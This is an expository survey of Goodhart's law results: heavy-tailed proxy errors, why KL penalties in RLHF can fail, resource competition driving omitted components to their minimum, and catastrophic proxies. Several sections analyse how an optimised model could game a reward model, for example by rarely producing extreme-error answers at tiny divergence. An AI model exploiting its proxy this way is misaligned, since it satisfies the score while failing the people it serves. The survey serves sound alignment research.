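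*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. When someone selects states that score at least t, their expected true value returns to the ordinary average as t rises, provided that V and E meet certain conditions. V and E must be independent, and V must have a finite average. E must be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed: the sum of two independent errors must exceed a high threshold about twice as often as a single error does, as happens when one huge error is nearly always responsible. The tail of V must also be sufficiently lighter than the tail of E: for some p above 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(E > t) must go to zero as t grows.

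The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges. States with a very low V need an even larger error to reach the threshold t, so few of them do. States with a V close to t are too rare to matter, because V has the lighter tail. States with a moderately large V still need a large error, and that combination is less likely than one enormous error. Most of the selected states therefore have an ordinary V, and within this range the selection barely favours the better ones. With the error in the table and a threshold of 100, a state with V = 1 needs an error above 99 and a state with V = −1 needs one above 101. The smaller error is only about 6% more likely, so the selected states have nearly the same mix of true values as the whole population.

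Kwa and colleagues show that the expected true value instead rises without limit if the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value, V, is independent of the error and has no upper limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers is near zero, and *strong* if it is negative. In one case, true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value rises and then stays level, so further selection neither helps nor harms. If the error instead follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the expected true value rises, then falls sharply and ends at 0.5, the same as with no selection.

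One rule of thumb estimates how far it is safe to select on a proxy whose errors follow a power law. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, choosing fewer than roughly the top half of candidates may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. When true value also follows a power law, selection can go much further before it becomes counterproductive, in one example to about the best candidate in four million.

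### Why a KL penalty does not prevent it

Developers who train language models with human feedback know that the reward model contains errors, so they usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure this distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over the answers the trained model gives. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

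Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail completely if the scores are heavy-tailed. If the original model's scores are distributed like those in the right-hand column of the table, about two answers in ten billion score above 1,000. A trained model could give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 15, at a divergence of about 0.17. A model that instead scores above a million on one answer in 100,000 gains the same 15 points at a divergence of only about 0.0003. By giving even higher-scoring answers even more rarely, a model can reach any average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. With a lighter tail, such as an exponential one, extreme answers are so improbable under the original model that the divergence doesn't shrink towards zero.

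Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value V is light-tailed, a very small divergence from the original model can change V's average only slightly. The trained model therefore gets an enormous reward but is about as useful as the original. This part of their argument doesn't require V and E to be independent.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both grow, and perhaps true value would too. They are more worried about the common practice of keeping the divergence near a fixed target. Once the average score is large, a model may raise its score more by using its limited divergence for more extreme errors than for better answers. A reward function with an upper limit would prevent this failure, but it introduces other distortions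 where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to reduce the size of a huge loss.

To see whether actual reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They had both models score 30,000 strings of random text fragments, and had the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, also score 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for text that Starling would score very highly. A model that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would have a divergence of more than 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, far less than a heavy-tailed reward would allow for that much divergence.

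These measurements suggest that the errors had light tails too, but a search can cover only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Earlier experiments on reward models had also found over-optimisation, which would not happen if the errors were both light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

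### Error that depends on true value

If the proxy's error is independent of true value, the proxy is as likely to overrate a bad state as a good one. This assumption is convenient but often implausible, because whatever makes a state bad may also cause the proxy to overrate it.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value, V, is standard normal and the proxy is exactly right except when V is between −1 and 1. In that range, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The proxy is correct on average at every level of true value, and its errors have light tails. But nearly all very high scores come from states in the noisy range, so expected true value levels off as the score rises. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it is 1, because states near the top of the range need smaller errors to reach a given score. If the errors occurred only where V is between −3 and −2,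 selecting for extreme scores would yield states with an expected true value of about −2, far below the average of 0.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which true value is at most 0 and can be arbitrarily negative. The proxy's error has mean 0 and the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail becomes slightly thicker as true value gets worse. As a result, expected true value goes to minus infinity as selection on the proxy becomes more extreme.

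Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse dependence more systematically. If V and E are jointly normal and V has the larger variance, true value always rises with the score, though dependence changes how fast. In their heavy-tailed example, true value is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly where it is close to 0. The expected true value then falls towards 0, its minimum, as the score rises. It falls faster when the tail of the error is *lighter*, because a very large error is then more certain to come from a state with almost no value. Heavy tails are therefore an unreliable warning sign when error and value depend on each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word "strong" for cases where true value goes to its minimum, which is a narrower use than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's.

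El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a simulation to show how dependence might arise in practice. A recommendation algorithm offers a user 100 items, one at a time, and the user's taste drifts towards what they have already seen. The measure used to compare algorithms is correct except that it underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure correlates at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the algorithm that scores highest on the measure provides a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence, but they suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users makes such failures more likely.

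### Lost gains and active destruction

In the results that assume independence, optimisation stops helping, or its gains disappear, but true value doesn't end up below its ordinary level. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, continuing to raise the threshold loses the improvement of 1.5 that a moderate threshold would have given. The selected states end up about as good as states chosen at random, and the same holds for every omitted component that is independent of the error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because the optimisation has achieved nothing. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post with theorems of this kind, argues that the word should mean an outcome much worse than average, as when an AI uses people's atoms for something else. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use it more strictly,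 for a proxy whose unlimited optimisation drives true value to its lowest possible level.

If true value falls back to its ordinary level, the harm depends on which states count as ordinary. For a language model, these are the original model's answers, which are often quite good. Carlsmith considers an optimiser that can rearrange all the matter it can reach. If the proxy carries no information about true value at the extreme, the expected true value of the optimiser's choice is the average over all the arrangements it could make. Almost all of these contain no people and nothing that people care about, so falling to that average would be an enormous loss compared with the present world. Carlsmith doesn't regard the argument as airtight, and he says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation between proxy and true value breaks down.

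True value can fall below the average of the options searched only if high scores tend to go with bad states. Competition for resources can cause this, as when the research department cuts the hours spent checking results to write more papers. It can also happen if the optimiser reaches a region where the proxy was never valid and bad states score highly, or if an adversary arranges for harmful states to score well. In each case the error depends on true value, so the reassuring half of the independence results no longer applies.

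Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from the mathematics in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that under strong optimisation, proxy and true value plausibly become negatively correlated by default, and true value may fall without limit. They reason that the conditions for a better outcome are narrow and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. But the theorems don't show how common the harmful kinds of error are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang obtain an unlimited fall by choosing an error whose tail is thickest where true value is lowest, and when error and true value are jointly normal, the dependence between them can be harmless. Treating destruction as the default requires a reason to expect bad states to score well on the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive one from limited resources.

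## What happens to omitted components when resources are limited

Optimising a proxy can do harm even if the proxy is measured perfectly. A content platform may measure its advertising revenue to the cent and still damage its users' well-being, because raising revenue takes up screen space and attention that their well-being also depends on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematical model of this competition for resources offers the most direct support for the premise that strong optimisation pushes anything the goal omits to an extreme.

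### Why omitted components end at their minimum

In the model, true value rises whenever one component rises and the others stay the same. Each component has a lower bound. A cost function c compares the resources a state requires with the resources available, and a state s is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0. Like true value, c rises with every component. The optimiser increases a subset proxy, which rises with each component it includes. All these functions are continuous. The model has no noise or uncertainty, so heavy-tailed errors do not affect the results.

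The first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted component is at its lower bound there. Neth gives a fuller version of the proof, which supposes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose the final state has the highest feasible proxy score, but some omitted component is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower that component slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy doesn't depend on it.
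3. The new state costs less, because cost rises with every component. Some resources are now free.
4. Spend them on a component that the proxy includes. Since cost is continuous, a small enough increase is affordable.
5. The proxy score has now gone up, so the original state did not have the highest score after all.

The proof does not use true value, so the omitted component ends at its minimum whether people care about it slightly or more than anything else. Neth points out that the theorem also covers proxies that share no component with true value, such as a measure y used as a proxy for x because the two have always risen together. If x uses any resources that could go to y, an optimiser of y will drive x to its minimum, and the correlation will disappear.

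In a review published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer warned that a cursory reader might think more is happening in the theorems than really is, because the assumptions that various functions always increase "are doing a lot of work". The crucial assumption in the first theorem is that cost always increases, which means that every component, at every level above its minimum, uses resources the optimiser could use elsewhere. Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, describes the result as an AI system taking any resources that were supporting a forgotten component and applying them to something else.

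The proof requires an optimiser that controls the resources the omitted components depend on, as a ranking algorithm controls what appears on a screen. Another reviewer objected that the model presupposes an AI system able to carry out arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers build systems for specific tasks and test them. But the optimiser doesn't need general abilities. A narrower system controls resources that fewer omitted components depend on, and the theorem applies only to those components.

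### The content platform in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with the content platform described earlier. A state lists the platform's advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, in that order, and true value is their sum. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and interface space. The proxy is again revenue plus engagement quality.

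Suppose the platform starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with little revenue or engagement quality but plenty of diversity and well-being, and no component can fall below 0. This starting state, the lower bounds and the figures that follow from them are our own. The lower bounds can't be negative in this example, because the square of a negative number rises as the number falls. Pushing diversity below 0 would use up resources, which contradicts the model's assumption about resource use. The table shows one route the optimiser could take.

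| State | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares in the starting state add up to only 80, so at first the optimiser can raise revenue and engagement quality without reducing diversity or well-being. It then begins to trade the second pair for the first. The early trades still increase true value, which reaches 20, the highest level the resources permit. After that, raising the proxy score by another 4 points lowers diversity and well-being by a combined 8 points, which brings true value back to 16. Gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy score takes another 2 points from the omitted components.

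The trades get worse because each component uses resources equal to its square. Raising a component from 7 to 8 uses 15 more units, while lowering one from 2 to 1 frees only 3. The optimiser keeps trading anyway because it accepts any increase in the proxy score, and the score doesn't include the components being lowered.

If the proxy also includes diversity, so that it omits only community well-being, the optimiser ends at about (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0). Well-being falls from 6 to 0, as the first theorem requires, but true value rises from 16 to 17.3, out of a maximum of 20. True value rises here because it is defined as the sum of the components. If it were their product, it would fall from 144 to 0.

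The same calculation works for any number of components. If there are n components and the proxy includes k of them, the best total is 10√n and the optimiser ends with 10√k, which is √(k/n) of the best total. That share is 71% when the proxy includes two components out of four, 87% for three out of four, and 99.5% for 99 out of 100. So when value is a sum and no component can fall below 0, an optimiser can minimise an omitted component and still preserve nearly all the value. Whether the result is a disaster depends partly on how low the components can go.

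### How far true value can fall

Neth uses a simpler case to show why the lower bounds matter. True value is x + y, where the two components might be happiness x and beauty y. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither component is below 0. The best feasible state has both components at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, the optimiser lowers y to 0 and raises x to about 4.25, so true value is also about 4.25.

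Now suppose that beauty can fall to −10, which represents a very ugly world. The optimiser will lower it to −10, because this frees a small amount of resources and raises happiness from 4.25 to 4.32. True value is then −5.7. If beauty can fall to −100, true value ends at about −95.7, and happiness is still no higher than 4.32. Lower bounds therefore lead to larger losses of true value, with almost no gain in happiness.

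The condition for this in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is *compactness*. For every level of true value, the set of states that are within the resource limits and worth at least that much, ignoring the lower bounds, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, someone who keeps moving away from the present state in any direction must eventually run out of resources or reach a state worth less than the chosen level. In the happiness and beauty example, neither component can rise above 4.32, so lowering one of them far enough brings the total below any given level.

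The theorem states that compactness holds if and only if, for every subset proxy, every component it omits and every level of true value, however low, there is some lower bound for that component at which optimising the proxy eventually brings true value to that level or below.

Compactness has this effect because it guarantees that, for any level u, one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. If an omitted component still has room to fall in that state, the optimiser can raise the score by lowering that component a little and raising one that the proxy includes. The new state must be worth less than u, since its score exceeds the highest available at u or above. An optimiser that approaches the best possible score will eventually exceed that highest score for good, and from then on every state it reaches will be worth less than u.

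Neth also gives a case without compactness. True value is x + 2y, resources allow x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Optimising y increases true value however low x can go, because each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. But if the proxy is x and y can fall to −10, the optimiser ends at x = 15 and y = −10, with a true value of −5. When compactness fails, the theorem's conclusion does not hold for at least one subset proxy, but optimising the others may still be disastrous.

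Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions that together guarantee compactness. The main one is that the true value gained from each additional unit of resources spent on a component never increases as the component grows, and approaches zero. For example, a city that keeps moving money from road repair to hospitals will gain less from each additional million it gives the hospitals, while each million it takes from the roads does more damage. The other conditions are that each unit of any component uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and that a component's contribution to value and its use of resources don't depend on the levels of the other components.

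Diminishing returns are common, but components less often contribute to value separately. The NeurIPS reviewer who complained about the increasing functions called separate contributions "an incredibly strong assumption". This assumption rules out the view that happiness, autonomy and diversity multiply one another's worth. The two conditions are sufficient for compactness but not necessary. For example, the case of happiness and beauty satisfies compactness even though adding a unit of beauty takes almost no resources when there is very little beauty.

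### Two objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is too weak to explain why optimising a proxy does harm. The theorem shows only that true value would fall if some lower bound were low enough, and the actual bounds may not be. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2. The optimiser destroys all the beauty, but true value rises from 4 to 4.25. If both start at 3, the same optimiser lowers true value from 6 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the starting state or the bounds. True value would also fall in the first case, from 4 to 3.96, if the lower bound on beauty were slightly lower, at −0.3.

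The outcome therefore depends heavily on how low each component can fall. Content diversity on a platform reaches its minimum when every user sees the same post, but users' well-being can keep falling long after it has stopped being good. Cross and colleagues summarise the model as giving conditions under which every proxy that omits one component is catastrophic, which is right only if the lower bounds are low enough. On the content platform, optimising a proxy that omits community well-being leaves things better than they were.

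Neth's other objection is that compactness is too strong, because it rules out any true value that has a lower limit. If no state can be worth less than 0, the set of states worth at least 0 includes every feasible state, and that set is unbounded because it is always possible to have less of everything. But optimising a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks states as the sum does, so the optimiser does the same thing as before, but compactness fails.

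Requiring compactness only at levels of true value above its lower limit would meet this objection. Neth's bounded function then satisfies the condition, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof still works at each of those levels. The conclusion becomes that true value gets arbitrarily close to its lower limit, provided the omitted component can fall far enough. No similar change answers the objection about the bounds, which concerns the facts of each case.

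### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions, which keep the lower bounds as they are. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state that maximises true value has at least one omitted component above its lower bound. Optimising the proxy leaves every omitted component at its lower bound, so under this condition it can't lead to the best feasible state.

The *Actual Balance* condition holds if some omitted component starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that component at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start.

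Actual Balance holds when happiness and beauty are both at 3, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails when both are at 2, and the optimiser then does no harm compared with the status quo. Minimal Balance holds in both cases because the best feasible state has plenty of beauty.

Neth supports Minimal Balance by imagining the components as parties bargaining over fixed resources. A proxy represents only some of these parties, and it would be surprising if the best agreement left all the others with nothing. He supports Actual Balance by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that things are usually the way they are for some reason. He connects this with Chesterton's Fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why someone put it up.

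Both conditions also assume less about true value than compactness does. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance needs only a fact about which states are best. But neither condition can show how much worse the outcome is. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, optimising happiness lowers true value only from 0.998 to 0.986 on Neth's bounded scale, but from 6 to 4.25 on the original scale.

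Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. On the content platform, the best state with no community well-being is worth 17.3, as is the best state with no diversity. Both are above the starting level of 16, so Actual Balance fails for the proxy made of revenue and engagement quality. Optimising that proxy still does harm, lowering true value to 14.1, because it minimises both omitted components together. A better condition for predicting harm would compare the starting state with the best state in which all the omitted components are at their lower bounds. That state is worth 14.1, which is below 16, so the condition holds.

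However it is worded, the Actual Balance condition comes close to stating the conclusion. The first theorem establishes that the omitted components end at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the present. Whether it would be worse depends on the case, and an optimiser can do more damage when the starting state is better. The condition seems right for the research department, where no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all. It seems wrong for a famine, where a relief agency that maximised the calories it delivered and ignored the variety of the food would probably leave people much better off than it found them.

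### Measuring the loss

Neth defines two measures of the value lost by optimising a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true value of the best feasible state minus the true value of the state where the proxy is highest. *Actual proxy loss* is the true value of the starting state minus the true value of the state where the proxy is highest. Ideal loss is always at least as large as actual loss, and a negative actual loss means that the optimiser improved on the starting state. The table shows both losses for the cases above, based on our own calculations.

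| Proxy and starting state | Start | Best | End | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness only, from (3, 3) | 6 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| Happiness only, from (2, 2) | 4 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| Revenue and engagement quality, from (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 | 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| The same plus diversity, from (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 | 20 | 17.3 | 2.7 | −1.3 |

The measures are useful for different decisions. According to Neth, it is worth finding out what true value is and maximising that instead if the expense is no greater than the ideal loss. An organisation that can't do this, and has to choose between optimising the proxy and leaving things alone, should look at the actual loss.

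The two measures can also move in opposite directions if resources grow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the cost function fixed, but an optimiser may discover better methods or reach new supplies. In the happiness and beauty example, if the limit rises from 20 to 200, an optimiser of happiness ends with a true value of 7.6, which is higher than even the better starting state's value of 6. But the best feasible state now has a value of 13.3, so the ideal loss has more than doubled, to 5.7. If true value is a sum, a powerful optimiser that expands the available resources could leave people better off than they are today while missing most of the possible gain. If true value is a product, growth doesn't help, because the final state still has a true value of zero.

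### When leaving something out does no harm

The first theorem assumes that every omitted component competes with the proxy for resources. Economists had already studied such competition among an employee's tasks, which draw on the same limited time and attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking, so teachers may give up teaching higher-order thinking to improve basic skills.

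In their model, if teachers don't mind having an uncertain income, the best reward for each unit of effort on basic skills is B₁ − B₂ × d. B₁ and B₂ are the values of another unit of effort on basic skills and thinking skills, respectively, and d is the amount of effort on thinking skills that the teacher drops for each unit added to basic skills. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, d is 0 and the best reward is 1. If each added unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking skills, the best reward is 0.5. If it displaces a full unit, the best reward is zero, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. But the tasks may also be complements, where working on one makes the other easier. If each added unit of effort on basic skills leads the teacher to add half a unit on thinking skills, d is −0.5 and the best reward rises to 1.5, because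 rewarding basic skills also increases effort on thinking skills.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which even a weak incentive makes the work worthless. A builder can divide his attention freely between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as care over details, which she can't. The job is worth nothing to her without some of these unmeasured qualities. Without a bonus, the builder doesn't mind how he divides his attention and will do as she asks. With any bonus for finishing on time, however small, he gives all his attention to that. The best contract is therefore a fixed price. When resources move this freely between components, keeping optimisation pressure low doesn't protect the components that the proxy omits.

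In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom (2018) relates the theory to well-known failures. He thinks pressure on BP's exploration arm for measurable results probably contributed to the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, because slight delays in repairing faulty parts or backup systems seemed to carry little risk. At the American bank Wells Fargo, branch managers under tightening sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but the penalties came to $185 million and the damage to its reputation was far greater. BP's neglect of safety resembles the model of limited resources, while the Wells Fargo case is closer to manipulation, since the managers found a worthless activity that raised the measure. These cases show that such failures happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often a proxy does harm, because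 people know about them only because they went badly.

The proof of the first theorem assumes that the optimiser can free resources by lowering the omitted component, then spend them on a higher score. Omitting a component can therefore be harmless if the component uses no resources. If being polite takes a salesperson no extra time, paying her by sales gives her no reason to be either rude or polite, so she will stay polite only until something else changes her behaviour.

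An omitted component may also improve as a by-product of optimising the proxy. Someone who tries to walk as many steps as possible each day will usually become fitter, even though her step counter doesn't measure fitness. This holds only over an ordinary range of step counts, and at 60,000 steps a day she is more likely to injure herself.

Finally, the proxy may be impossible to achieve without the omitted component. Suppose a worker's output is the number of hours he works each day multiplied by the number of hours he has off, because he works better when rested. An employer who maximises output and cares nothing for rest will still give him 12 hours off, since 12 × 12 is the largest product available from 24 hours. But if the worker would be happiest with 16 hours off, he gets four fewer than he wants, because the employer gives only as much rest as is best for output.

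This protection also lasts only while the employer has no substitute for rest. If a drug kept the worker equally alert at all hours, output would depend only on the hours he worked, and his time off would fall to zero. By-products may also disappear if the optimiser finds a way to raise the proxy without producing them. A component that survives moderate optimisation because it is useful may therefore disappear under stronger optimisation, as freedom does in Yudkowsky's argument about happiness.

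An omitted component can also survive because the optimiser doesn't control everything. Other people may defend it, or unrelated events may replenish it. Neth accepts that this might prevent harm but thinks it would be unwise to rely on it, since outside events would have to keep working in people's favour.

### The long run

The model doesn't specify how fast optimisation proceeds or what route it takes, so both theorems describe only where it ends up. Neth notes that nothing follows about the short run without further assumptions about the optimiser's path. On the content platform, if the optimiser follows the route in the table, true value falls back to its starting level only when the proxy reaches 99% of its maximum. If the optimiser stopped at 95%, true value would be about 17.9, well above the starting level.

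The optimiser could instead do harm immediately by going straight from (2, 2, 6, 6) to near (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0), which raises the proxy score from 4 to 5 but cuts true value from 16 to 5. This wastes most of the resources, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's basic model permits it. They rule out such waste in some of their proposals for interrupting or redirecting the optimiser, which depend on people acting before too much has changed.

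## How accurate a proxy must be for strong optimisation to be safe

A proxy can be slightly wrong about true value in ways other than omitting a component. Designers who can't capture true value exactly will want to know how large an error is safe. Two papers from 2026 address this. Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test must be to reject every catastrophic proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it.

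### Optimisers and catastrophic proxies

In Cross and colleagues' model, researchers train an agent and compare its goal with true value. They let the agent optimise the world if the two are similar enough by some standard. This standard covers every possible state, which gives them an advantage over real researchers, whose tests cover only the cases that somebody tries.

In this model, an *optimiser* is a rule that turns one probability distribution over states into another. Its inputs are a goal, a starting distribution that gives every state some chance, and a number k that represents optimising power. When k is 0, the distribution stays the same. Raising k never lowers the expected score. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states that score close to the maximum, and the expected score approaches the maximum. These last two conditions are equivalent if scores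 have an upper and a lower limit. Without an upper limit, an optimiser could raise the expected score through tiny chances of enormous scores, as a language model can under a KL penalty, while leaving almost all the probability on worthless states.

The *Boltzmann optimiser*, for example, multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × score) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Another optimiser picks a single top-scoring state whenever k is above 0.

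A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser, the expected true value ends up at or below η as k grows. It is simply *catastrophic* if η is the lowest true value of any state. A proxy that leads some optimisers to disaster and others to a good state doesn't meet this definition. The definition is also relative to the available states, so if an agent can only choose the colour of a wall, a catastrophic proxy leads to the ugliest colour.

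### One misjudged state

The simplest version has a finite number of states, each with a true value between 0, the worst imaginable, and 1, the best. The researchers guarantee that the proxy differs from true value in at most a fraction β of the states. If no state has a true value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can still meet this guarantee whenever β allows even one wrong state. The proof uses a proxy that gives the worst state a score of 1 and scores every other state correctly. The worst state then has the highest score, with no ties, so every optimiser ends there.

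Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. A turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash. The table shows how much people value each of the four states and the probability that a Boltzmann optimiser would assign to each if all four were equally likely at the start.

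| State | True value | Proxy score | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 28% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 23% | 4% | 0% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 17% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 | 25% | 31% | 70% | 99.3% |
| Expected true value | | | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

With four states, a proxy with one wrong score disagrees with true value in 25% of them, and most people would call it a bad proxy. Each extra switch doubles the number of states, so a junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576. A proxy with one wrong score then agrees with true value in more than 99.9999% of them. With 40 switches there are about 1.1 trillion states, which makes checking them one by one impractical.

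The optimising power needed for a disaster grows much more slowly than the number of settings. Suppose the proxy gives the crash a score of 1 and every other setting at most 0.9. The crash then has at least an even chance of being chosen once e^(0.1k) equals the number of settings. That happens at about k = 139 for 20 switches and k = 277 for 40. Doubling the number of switches squares the number of settings to check but only doubles the power sufficient for the crash. The formula assumes that the optimiser can find one setting among a trillion, which may be very hard for a real system.

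The result is less bleak if some states are perfect. Suppose going straight on had a true value of 1. If the proxy gave the crash a score of 1 too, an optimiser could end at either state, so the proxy wouldn't be catastrophic. It would be catastrophic only if it also scored going straight on below 1. In general, if there are at least three levels of true value, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. So when people would be completely satisfied with many different states, a proxy can contain more errors without being catastrophic.

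Some of this reassurance comes from the strict definition of "catastrophic". In the railway example with a perfect state, a Boltzmann optimiser that starts from equal probabilities ends with a 50% chance of a crash. No railway would accept that risk, but it isn't catastrophic in the technical sense.

### Tests of average agreement

A finite list of states may seem artificial, and so may a proxy that is exactly right everywhere else, so Cross and colleagues also consider a world described by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. True value and the proxy both vary continuously and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. They draw states at random from some smooth distribution and require the probability that the proxy differs from true value by more than α to be below β. However small α and β are, and whatever true value is, some catastrophic proxy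 meets this requirement.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the proxy may exceed it in fewer than 1% of the sampled states. A catastrophic proxy that passes can be built in four steps:

1. Start with true value and cut off its extremes, so that scores run from 0.025 to 0.975. No score changes by more than 0.025, which is within the tolerance.
2. Find a state whose true value is 0 and raise a narrow spike there, with its tip at exactly 1.
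3. Somewhere else, sink an equally narrow spike down to 0, so that the scores cover the full range.
4. Make both spikes so thin that the test lands on them less than 1% of the time.

The tip of the first spike is now the only state that scores 1. Any optimiser will therefore concentrate on states ever closer to it, and the true value of those states approaches 0.

Random sampling can miss a spike that is fairly wide along each dimension if the world has many dimensions. A spike that extends 0.1 in every direction from its tip takes up 20% of a line of length 1, about 3% of a unit square and 0.4% of a unit cube. In ten dimensions it takes up about one part in four billion, and a description of the actual world would need far more than ten dimensions.

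Concentrating the test on bad states helps less than one might expect. Cross and colleagues consider a world with a single worst state and a test that examines only that state. A proxy that passes can't be fully catastrophic, because it is right about the worst state. But its spike can be right next to the worst state, where true value is almost as low.

Limiting the proxy's largest error would make strong optimisation safe. If the proxy is never off by more than 0.05 in any state, the state it ranks highest is within 0.1 of the best in true value. The proxy can overrate the chosen state by at most 0.05 and underrate the best state by at most 0.05, so if their true values differed by more than 0.1, it would have ranked the best state higher. But nobody can confirm such a limit by sampling, because the error could spike between any two samples.

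The limit on the proxy's error may not have to cover every state if the optimiser can't reach all of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assumes a known limit that may rise with distance from the system's original behaviour. A system that can move only a certain distance can then gain no more from errors than the limit at that distance. If scores are bounded, some limit always exists, but it is useful only if it is low enough at the distances that matter. The paper treats finding and checking a limit for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem. It also points out that a system allowed to move further won't necessarily find larger errors, because the proxy may be no less accurate on the extra behaviours it can reach.

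### Wrong exchange rates

The spiked proxy may seem contrived, since it gives its highest score to something people think is terrible. A trade-off proxy is more sensible. Its exchange rates between the components of true value are wrong, but it still rises whenever any component rises and the rest stay the same. Designers would have a proxy of this kind if they had listed everything people care about and made sure that their system gave weight to all of it.

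How much harm a trade-off proxy can do depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states in which no component can rise without another falling. Optimising such a proxy always leads to the frontier, because anywhere else the optimiser could still raise one component without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the components have limits, for any state on the frontier, some trade-off proxy ranks that state above all other feasible ones. An η-catastrophic trade-off proxy therefore exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a true value of η or less.

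Their example is an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its objective includes the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, and it has accurate figures for both. With a fixed budget, it can serve many cheap meals or a few excellent ones. The frontier includes a state with the maximum number of meals and the minimum satisfaction, so optimising some proxy for the trade-off between them leads to that state.

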